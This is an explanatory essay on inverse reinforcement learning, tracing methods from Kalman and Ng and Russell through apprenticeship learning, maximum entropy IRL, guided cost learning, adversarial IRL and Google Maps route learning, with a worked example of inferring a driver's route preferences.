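# Learning interpretable rewards from demonstrations for tasks with several high-level objectives

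## Teaching an agent its goal by showing the task

Inverse optimal control (IOC), called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in most papers, is a family of methods that infer a person's apparent goal from recordings of them performing a task. These methods express the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, high for what the person appears to seek and low for what they appear to avoid. An agent (a robot or program that chooses actions) can then plan or train to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have applied these methods to helicopter aerobatics, walking robots' footsteps and predicting taxi drivers' routes.

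Methods for learning a goal from demonstrations exist because people can often do a task without being able to write down what doing it well means. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks students, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Most riders could easily demonstrate the skill but would struggle to answer the question.

A driver goes from home to a shop every evening. She always takes the ring road, which takes 15 minutes, instead of the road through town, which takes 20. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to run the same errand could program its goal by hand, train it to copy her turns, or infer from her choice that she wants a short travel time and let the car plan the route. All three approaches produce the same trip on an ordinary evening. But if roadworks close the ring road, the car that copies her turns drives up to the barrier,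 while a car with the goal of a short travel time replans through town.

### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IOC describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in. For the driver, these are the junctions on the map.
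- $A$ is the set of actions, here the roads she can take out of a junction.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before, and this is what "Markov" refers to.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the driver it is minus the number of minutes that the stretch of road takes.
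- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the total reward an agent can expect by following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

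An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and no reward after arrival, the ring road has a value of −15 and the town route −20, so the optimal policy takes the ring road. Optimal control methods find such a policy when $T$ and $R$ are known. Reinforcement learning addresses the harder case, where the agent has to learn by trial how the world responds to its actions and what rewards follow.

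IOC reverses this calculation, inferring the reward from a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. Each demonstration is a sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \ldots$ recorded while someone performed the task. In the textbook version of the problem, everything in the MDP is known except $R$. The aim is to find an estimate $\hat{R}$ that best explains the demonstrations, usually assuming that the demonstrator acted optimally or close to it.

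### Writing the reward, copying the behaviour, inferring the reward

When a task already has a score, the obvious choice is to write the reward by hand. Parr doubts, for instance, that learning from observed behaviour makes sense in finance, where costs and rewards have a real basis. A reward for driving is harder to write. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car joining a congested motorway from a slip road. A designer might give +1 to an action that narrows the speed difference between this car and the one alongside it, within a set distance of the junction, and −1 to an action that widens the difference. The car will then match the speed of the traffic, but the rule doesn't make it merge at a safe distance behind the car alongside or stop it from cutting in just ahead of the next one.

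The designer can add a term for each gap, but each new term needs a weight. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning from an expert partly because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off several concerns.

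An example from robotics shows how much work is involved. Crusher, an off-road vehicle from a research project by the US defence agency DARPA, covered thousands of kilometres of rough country, typically driving 0.5 to 10 kilometres between waypoints that people gave it. Its planner searched for the lowest-cost path across a map that assigned a cost to every patch of ground. According to the draft textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation*, the code that turned sensor readings into those costs needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other part of the system. Nearly every change elsewhere, such as a new sensor or a revised planner, meant that engineers had to change or at least recheck the costs.

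A hand-written reward can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes rewards that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. For example, if someone rewards the car for each minute on the ring road because that is the quick way to the shop, the car may circle the ring road instead of going to the shop. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight confusion of the two makes an agent perform badly by the true reward. Its warning covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones, so inferring a reward does not necessarily avoid the problem.

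Learning from demonstrations avoids writing a reward by hand. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that replicate the behaviour directly and methods that learn the objectives behind it. Direct replication is called behavioural cloning. The engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations and, without using a reward, fits a policy to them by supervised learning, which trains a predictor on labelled examples.

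Cloning can work surprisingly well. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University drove a vehicle, recorded coarse camera images along with his steering angles, and trained a neural network to predict the angle from the image. The network, ALVINN, had 30 by 32 input units, one hidden layer of five units, and 30 output units. Osa and colleagues count it among the field's first successes and credit it with driving autonomously across North America. However, Pomerleau took special precautions, including generating synthetic training data and giving extra emphasis to hard examples.

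*An Invitation to Imitation* describes a simpler experiment that shows what happens without such precautions. A person drove a car in a video game, and a standard supervised method learned to map screenshots to steering angles. The resulting policy left the road three or four times a lap. None of the usual causes explained this. A linear predictor was rich enough for the task, the errors on held-out data were close to those on the training data, and no amount of extra data fixed the problem.

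The trouble is that a policy's own mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose it errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as the images resemble those in the training data. Over $T$ steps one would hope for about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes. But the first mistake takes the car off the centre of the road, where the human driver hardly ever was, and the policy has no examples of how to recover. In the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore costs up to $T - t + 1$ mistakes, and summing over all the steps at which it could happen gives

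$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the length of the task. For a drive of 100 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, the hoped-for figure is 0.1 mistakes per drive and the worst case is about 5. Researchers call this compounding error.

One remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), still relies on copying the teacher. The learned policy drives, and the teacher supplies the steering angle they would have preferred at each moment, which the system records but doesn't execute. The engineer adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the round. The policy now has examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. In the video game, with the same number of examples from the teacher, failures fell to nearly zero per lap. For a broad class of learning methods, DAgger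 also guarantees that either the prediction problem becomes too hard to solve with small error or one of the policies trained along the way makes only about $T\varepsilon$ mistakes.

Compounding error is therefore a reason to avoid naive cloning, but it isn't enough on its own to justify inferring rewards. DAgger, however, needs a teacher who remains available to label the situations the policy reaches. It also leaves the agent purely reactive if the policy was reactive to begin with. A drone trained this way flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot, but in a typical crash it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another.

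A vehicle like Crusher has to choose a path over kilometres of ground, so it can't just react to the current image. Its engineers already had a planner that could look ahead, but the planner lacked a good set of costs (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). IOC supplies these costs. An expert drives the robot between waypoints, and an algorithm searches for a cost function under which the expert's path is the best one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most such algorithms as a loop of two coupled steps that gradually adjusts the reward. It also notes that several rewards may fit the same behaviour equally well.

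The main difference from cloning is that the demonstrations supply the goal and a planner works out how to reach it on each new stretch of ground. This requires solving a planning problem, often many times during learning. *An Invitation to Imitation* still favours this approach, arguing that cost functions generalise more broadly than policies, and advises engineers to learn policies directly only where planning with learned costs takes too much computation.

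### From Kalman's question to Ng and Russell

The idea was studied in optimal control before machine learning took it up. In optimal control, an engineer chooses a performance index, a formula that scores a machine's behaviour over time, and computes the controller that is best by that index. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the reverse problem of finding every performance index for which a given controller is optimal. He fully analysed a restricted case, where the machine and the controller are linear and unchanging, the state is measurable, the losses are quadratic and there is a single control variable.

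The restrictions turned out to matter. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the quadratic index may include a term that multiplies state by control, then every linear system whose feedback depends only on its current state is optimal for some index. When the choice of costs is this broad, knowing that a controller is optimal for one of them reveals little about what its designer wanted.

Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a policy useless without changing the reward.

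Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first full treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They thought a solution could let a machine learn a skill from an expert or help researchers find out what a natural system is optimising. Their algorithms handled cases where the whole policy is known and, more realistically, where only a finite set of recorded sequences is available. They tested the algorithms on simple problems.

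Ng and Russell also wrote in the paper that the reward function, more than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a claim later authors often repeat. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) rightly list it as a presupposition of the approach rather than a proven result.

The field has two names because of this history, and authors who distinguish inverse optimal control (IOC) from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) disagree about the difference. *An Invitation to Imitation* prefers "inverse optimal control" because the methods usually assume that the environment's dynamics are known, as optimal control does, whereas reinforcement learning treats them as unknown. Arora and Doshi instead say that IOC aims to find a function from states to actions, while IRL aims to find a reward. Ab Azar, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi (2020) review the history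 of the two, including their connections and differences, in *From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning*. In what follows, both names mean inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

### Two claims about inferred rewards

Supporters of IOC make two separate claims for it. One, about performance, is that IOC suits tasks whose reward people would state in high-level concepts and which the agent must carry out in new situations. A high-level concept is a measured property that people name and care about, such as minutes travelled, unlike the brightness of a pixel or the current in a motor. The performance claim rests on five premises.

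1. People can demonstrate such a task more easily than they can write down its reward.
2. A reward built from high-level concepts can capture what the task demands, including the balance between several objectives.
3. Demonstrations, together with a sound assumption about how people choose and err, contain enough information to pick out that reward.
4. The recovered reward remains right in situations that the demonstrations did not cover, where a copied policy would go wrong.
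5. The agent can find behaviour that earns a high reward in those new situations.

The other claim is that a learned reward that people can read, check and change is a good way to specify an agent's goal. This matters beyond robots on rough ground because researchers, most prominently Russell, have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values, as Evans and a co-author noted in a post on the Alignment Forum. The claim about readable rewards needs four more premises.

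6. A reward function can express the goal that people have in mind.
7. A learned reward can take a readable form and still account for the demonstrations about as well as an unreadable one would.
8. People who read the reward can tell what behaviour it will produce, and can find and mend its errors.
9. An agent that pursues the resulting reward serves people's purposes better than an agent that gets its goal by other means.

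## How a reward is recovered from demonstrations

The third premise is that demonstrations contain enough information to pick out a reward. Whether this is true depends partly on how many rewards an algorithm has to choose between. Most early algorithms narrowed the choice by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the minutes a road takes. Engineers chose the features by hand, and the algorithm worked out the weights from the demonstrations.

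### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Suppose the driver moves house and now has three routes to the shop. Route A takes 20 minutes and passes a school. Route B takes 25 minutes and route C takes 30, and neither passes a school. Over ten trips she takes A once, B six times and C three times. With two features, minutes and schools passed, the reward for a trip is

$$R = w_{\text{min}} \times \text{minutes} + w_{\text{school}} \times \text{schools passed},$$

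and IOC has to find the two weights.

In general, $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$, $w$ is the list of weights, and the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, each feature times its weight, added up. The feature expectations of a policy are the total amounts of each feature that an agent can expect to collect by following it:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

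The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. With no discounting, the driver's ten trips average 26 minutes and 0.1 schools.

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. So an agent whose trips also average 26 minutes and 0.1 schools does as well as the driver by her own standards, even if her weights are unknown. This holds only if her reward is a weighted sum of these two features. If she also dislikes steep hills, an agent could match both averages while taking steep roads she would avoid.

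### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm on this fact and called the task apprenticeship learning. Their method needs the features, the MDP without its reward, a way of solving the MDP once it has a reward, and an estimate $\mu_E$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations. It then runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
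3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Written out, step 2 in round $i$ chooses

$$w^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{j < i} \; w \cdot \left(\mu_E - \mu^{(j)}\right).$$

This step treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, and finds the direction that best separates the demonstrator's point from all the others. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, performs the same calculation.

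When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list earns within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's total reward, or more, under the demonstrator's true weights $w^*$. A designer can look through the list and pick a good one. Alternatively, the agent can choose among the policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. For such a mixture $\tilde\pi$,

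$$\left|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\right| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop always ends, and they bounded how many demonstrations it needs. With $k$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. The bound is very cautious. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 on a total reward of at most 10, and 95% confidence, it asks for about 7,000 demonstrations.

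In practice, the method needed far fewer demonstrations. In one test, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. The agent came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. The copying methods were simple, though. One repeated the expert's action in squares the expert had visited and moved at random everywhere else.

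The better-known test used a highway simulator. The car drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten more recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the authors then picked a policy by inspection. They had no true reward to score the results against, but they judged that the learned policies imitated all five styles. The table gives part of the results for two styles, one that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and one that stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars.

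| Style | Feature | Demonstrator's frequency | Learned policy's frequency | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nice | Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 | 0.0077 |
| Nice | Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 | 0.0078 |
| Nice | Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Middle lane | Collision | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |
| Middle lane | Left lane | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.2765 |
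| Middle lane | Middle lane | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.8126 |
| Middle lane | Right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.5099 |

Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, and for the nice driver they do. The weights for the middle-lane driver are harder to justify. The demonstrator never entered the left or right lane, so nothing in the demonstration distinguishes the two, yet the penalty for the right lane is nearly twice as large. Somebody who read these weights as the driver's preferences would conclude that he dislikes the right lane more than the left. Abbeel and Ng warn against this reading. Their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations, and the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the demonstrator's reward.

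In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano treats the learned weights as a classifier that tells the demonstrator apart from the agent's earlier attempts. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. The weights may then reward collecting stars, because stars distinguish the person from the agent. An agent trained on that reward may get very few points even if it could have matched the person's score. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes this case by assuming that the agent can find an optimal policy for any weights, which is often untrue of hard tasks. Christiano adds that with a linear reward, a person might spot the problem just by looking at the coefficients.

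### Maximum entropy

In the route example, assuming that the driver behaves optimally reveals little about the weights. If she dislikes long trips and B is her best route, then passing a school must be worse for her than 5 extra minutes of driving. It could be as bad as 6 extra minutes or as bad as 600. The assumption also can't explain why she sometimes takes C, which is slower than B and passes no fewer schools.

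Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described two ambiguities in the earlier approach. A given policy can be optimal for many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere. Many mixtures of behaviour can also have the same feature expectations. For example, suppose there were also a route D, which takes 35 minutes and passes no school. Twenty trips would average 26 minutes and 0.1 schools whether they were made up of 2 by A, 12 by B and 6 by C, or 2 by A, 15 by B and 3 by D.

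They solved this by choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. Entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The chosen distribution therefore favours one trajectory over another only as much as matching the feature expectations requires.

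Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the total features along a trajectory $\tau$. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) = \mu_E$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $w$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w \cdot \phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0.$$

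Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers $w$ are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$, about 2.72. The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

To find the weights, one maximises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is $L(w) = w \cdot \mu_E - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

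$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\,\phi(\tau),$$

the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's. If the demonstrator collects more of a feature than the model does, its weight goes up. If she collects less, its weight goes down. At the best weights the two sets of feature expectations are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance still applies. Where actions have certain outcomes, the likelihood has no misleading local peaks, and simple gradient ascent finds the best weights.

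A real map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two sweeps over the states instead. A backward sweep from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths onward from each junction, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward sweep from the start then calculates how often the model's paths use each stretch of road. Where actions have random outcomes, the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

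### Fitting the driver's weights

With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, for an average of 25 minutes and 0.333 schools. The driver averages 26 minutes and 0.1 schools, so the gradient is +1 for minutes and −0.233 for schools. The first step therefore raises the weight on minutes, as if she preferred longer trips. Once the school weight is low enough to explain why she avoids A, her preference for B over C pulls the weight on minutes below zero.

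This example is small enough to solve directly. She takes B twice as often as C, and the only difference between them is 5 minutes, so

$$\frac{6}{3} = e^{\,w_{\text{min}}(25-30)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{min}} = -\frac{\ln 2}{5} \approx -0.139.$$

She takes A one-sixth as often as B, although A is 5 minutes faster:

$$\frac{1}{6} = e^{\,w_{\text{min}}(20-25) + w_{\text{school}}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{school}} = -\ln 12 \approx -2.485.$$

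Dividing the second weight by the first gives 17.9, so if the model is right, she would drive up to about 18 extra minutes to avoid a school.

This ratio is more informative than either weight alone. Measuring time in hours changes the first weight to −8.318 but not the trade-off. The size of the weights also depends on how consistently she chooses. If both were twice as large, the model would predict A on 2% of trips, B on 78% and C on 20%. That would describe a driver who takes her favourite route more often but would still accept about 18 more minutes to avoid a school.

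Even the ratio is uncertain. If she takes route A on an eleventh trip, the ratio drops from 18 minutes to 13. If she had never taken A, the best-fitting school weight would be minus infinity. The three routes also differ by at most 10 minutes, so the figure of 18 assumes that each minute still matters equally to her beyond that range. Two weights can reproduce any split among these three routes, so a perfect fit is not evidence that she dislikes route A because of schools.

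### The taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to real drivers, using many more trips and features. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They described each path with 22 features, which were the miles driven on each road type, speed class and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. After discarding about 30% of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

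Each model had to predict the route between a known start and destination. One competing model predicted the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, searches for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin. The action-based model assumes that drivers choose each turn separately, with a probability that depends on the best route onward from that turn.

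| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model performs slightly better than the action-based model, and the difference is statistically significant. The paper explains this difference with a map of three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. The action-based model divides the probability equally between the two possible first turns, so the two paths that share a first turn get 25% each and the other path gets 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third.

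The gain over predicting the fastest route is larger, at almost 10 percentage points on the stricter measure, which supports the idea that drivers care about more than time. But the best model matched less than 90% of the route on nearly half the trips. The test measures only how well the weights predict routes, because the taxi drivers' true weights are unknown.

A person can still interpret the weights, however. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds by fixing the speed on interstate highways at 65 miles per hour, which gives ratios like the driver's 18 minutes. On that scale, each additional road segment in a path carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds, in addition to the penalties for turns and road types.

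### From hand-picked features to neural networks

A reward that is a weighted sum of features depends on someone choosing those features well. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers extended maximum entropy inverse optimal control (IOC) to continuous movement and gradually let the learning algorithm choose the features.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, dealt first with the partition function. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, computing $Z$ means considering every possible movement, and the work grows exponentially with the number of joints. Their method considers only small changes to the demonstrated movement. It approximates the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic curve, which gives

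$$\log P \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the total reward with respect to the $d$ action values, and $H$ is its curvature. The likelihood is highest for rewards that put the demonstration at a sharp peak, where the slope is zero and any small change in the actions lowers the total reward.

The demonstrator therefore only has to be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor overall route. In a simulated navigation task with demonstrations of this kind, their method found the right behaviour, while standard maximum entropy IOC didn't, however many demonstrations it had. However, their method ignores whatever a demonstrator's choice of overall route could reveal.

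One version of the method learned the reward as a weighted sum of features, and another used a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to learn a nonlinear function of them. When a simulated arm's features recorded only the position of its tip, only the Gaussian process version learned the reward. The method also learned from human driving, using sixteen 13-second examples of each style. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 for the person. The learned tailgater followed as closely as the person did but drove at only 97.5 kilometres per hour, compared with 115.3.

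People still chose the driving features, which included speed, distance from the centre of the lane and position relative to other cars. But a Gaussian process combines them in a way that gives no single weight per feature to read. Levine and Koltun instead plotted the learned rewards around the other cars. The plots show high reward in front of other cars for the aggressive driver and behind them for the tailgater. Plotting works well for two dimensions of space, but a reward that depends on many features is much harder to draw.

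Neural networks took this further. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a network. The gradient keeps nearly the same form, because the features were only ever the derivative of the reward with respect to its weights. For a network with parameters $\theta$ it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \frac{\partial r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

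The early tests used small, artificial problems in which a computer could solve the MDP exactly.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, brought neural costs to a physical robot whose dynamics nobody had modelled. They estimated the partition function from sample movements. With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, $M$ samples $\tau_j$ that the robot produces with probability $q(\tau_j)$, and a cost $c_\theta$, the method minimises

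$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrated movements, and the second raises the cost of other movements, especially those whose current cost is low. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the robot trying some movements more often than others.

Random movements make poor samples because almost none of them come close to doing the task. So the algorithm alternates between improving the robot's policy a little under the current cost and using movements from that policy to improve the cost. The method is named for the way the policy guides the sampling towards useful movements.

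The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which they taught by moving its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. A hand-written cost function for this task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The robot succeeded every time with guided cost learning and never with relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method. In the other task, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup, using camera images to work out where the cup was. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with guided cost learning, compared with 10% with the earlier method. It never succeeded with a simpler cost function that lacked the network's hidden layers.

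The robot achieved the 84.7% success rate with policies it learned together with the cost for each new position of the cup. When the researchers kept the learned cost and trained a new policy on it from scratch, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues concluded that, for complex movements, the learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally. They suggested that an engineer could keep the policy and discard the cost. This is reasonable if the robot only needs to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main reason for inferring a goal.

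The networks for the simulated tasks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. The researchers supplied their knowledge of the task in other ways. For the dish rack, they defined the cost's input as the gripper's position and speed relative to the target, which already included the goal's location. They also added a penalty that pushed the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration, because they assumed that a demonstrator makes constant progress. The method removed much of the work of designing features, but engineers still had to decide what the cost could depend on and how it should behave.

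### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The next step made Christiano's comparison with a classifier literal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. In their version the samples are the agent's actions and the real data are the demonstrator's. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator:

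$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The agent's own probability of taking the action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is already known, so the discriminator only has to learn $f_\theta$. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the agent, whose reward is

$$\log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta) = f_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

So $f_\theta$ acts as the reward, and the second term encourages the agent to vary its actions, as maximum entropy requires. When the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the optimal discriminator outputs $D = \tfrac{1}{2}$ everywhere. The formula then gives $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy.

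For the driver's choice between the three routes, $f$ would be −2.30 for A, −0.51 for B and −1.20 for C. These are the logarithms of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the fractions of the time she took each route. The weighted sum gives the same rewards up to a constant, but it also shows that she trades 18 minutes against a school, which a reader cannot learn from the three logarithms alone.

Fu and colleagues saw a related problem, that such a reward is tied to the environment in which the demonstrator acted. They therefore split it into two parts,

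$$f = g(s,a) + \left[\gamma\, h(s') - h(s)\right],$$

where $h$ is meant to absorb how promising each state is in that environment, leaving the underlying reward in $g$. In simulated tests, a version of $g$ that depended only on the state carried over to changed environments. Both parts are still neural networks, so the split doesn't make the reward any easier to read.

Adversarial IRL imitated behaviour about as well as its closest rival, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a similar contest but recovers no reward. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. On a simulated four-legged walker, adversarial IRL scored 1,238.6, GAIL 1,358.7 and the demonstrator 1,537.9. On a two-legged runner, the scores were 1,839.8, 1,642.8 and 1,811.2, in the same order. An earlier adversarial design, which evaluated whole trajectories at once, failed on every task except a pendulum.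 Inferring a reward therefore reduced performance little or not at all. However, the demonstrators were policies trained on a known reward, so the results don't show how well the method performs when human demonstrators make mistakes.

### Linear and neural rewards on the same roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares several forms of reward on the same trips, which shows how much a neural reward gains when people already have good features. None of these robot experiments measures that gain. The researchers trained on 110 million routes from users' recorded trips, over a road network with about 200 million states. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type.

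Their algorithm combines the earlier methods. For the first few steps of a trip, it weights all paths by their exponentiated reward, as maximum entropy IOC does, and after that it assumes the single best route. With a horizon of ten steps, it trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy IOC and was slightly more accurate. The table shows how often, in nine metropolitan areas, the best route under each reward exactly matched the traveller's route.

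| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | n/a | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | n/a | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One learned value per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and values per segment | about 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

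Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the more readable form of reward was nearly as accurate on this task. Learning the weights instead of tuning penalties by hand improved accuracy by nearly three points for cars and over four for two-wheelers.

The largest gain came from giving every road segment its own reward value. There are 360 million of these values, too many to read in full, but each belongs to a place on the map, so an engineer can check the unusual ones. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The learned value for that segment was large enough to cancel the error, so it reflects a correction to the map more than what drivers want.

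The trips may also slightly misrepresent people's preferences. Google collected them while people were using the app's navigation, so its suggestions may have influenced the routes they took. More broadly, the researchers acknowledge that even after they filtered out poor routes, their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really prefer.

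## What it means for a reward to be high-level

In the Google Maps experiment, a weighted sum of features predicted routes nearly as well as a neural network, probably because engineers had already supplied useful features such as travel time and road type. The claim that IOC suits tasks with a high-level reward depends on having features like these, so evaluating it requires knowing which features count as high-level and who supplies them.

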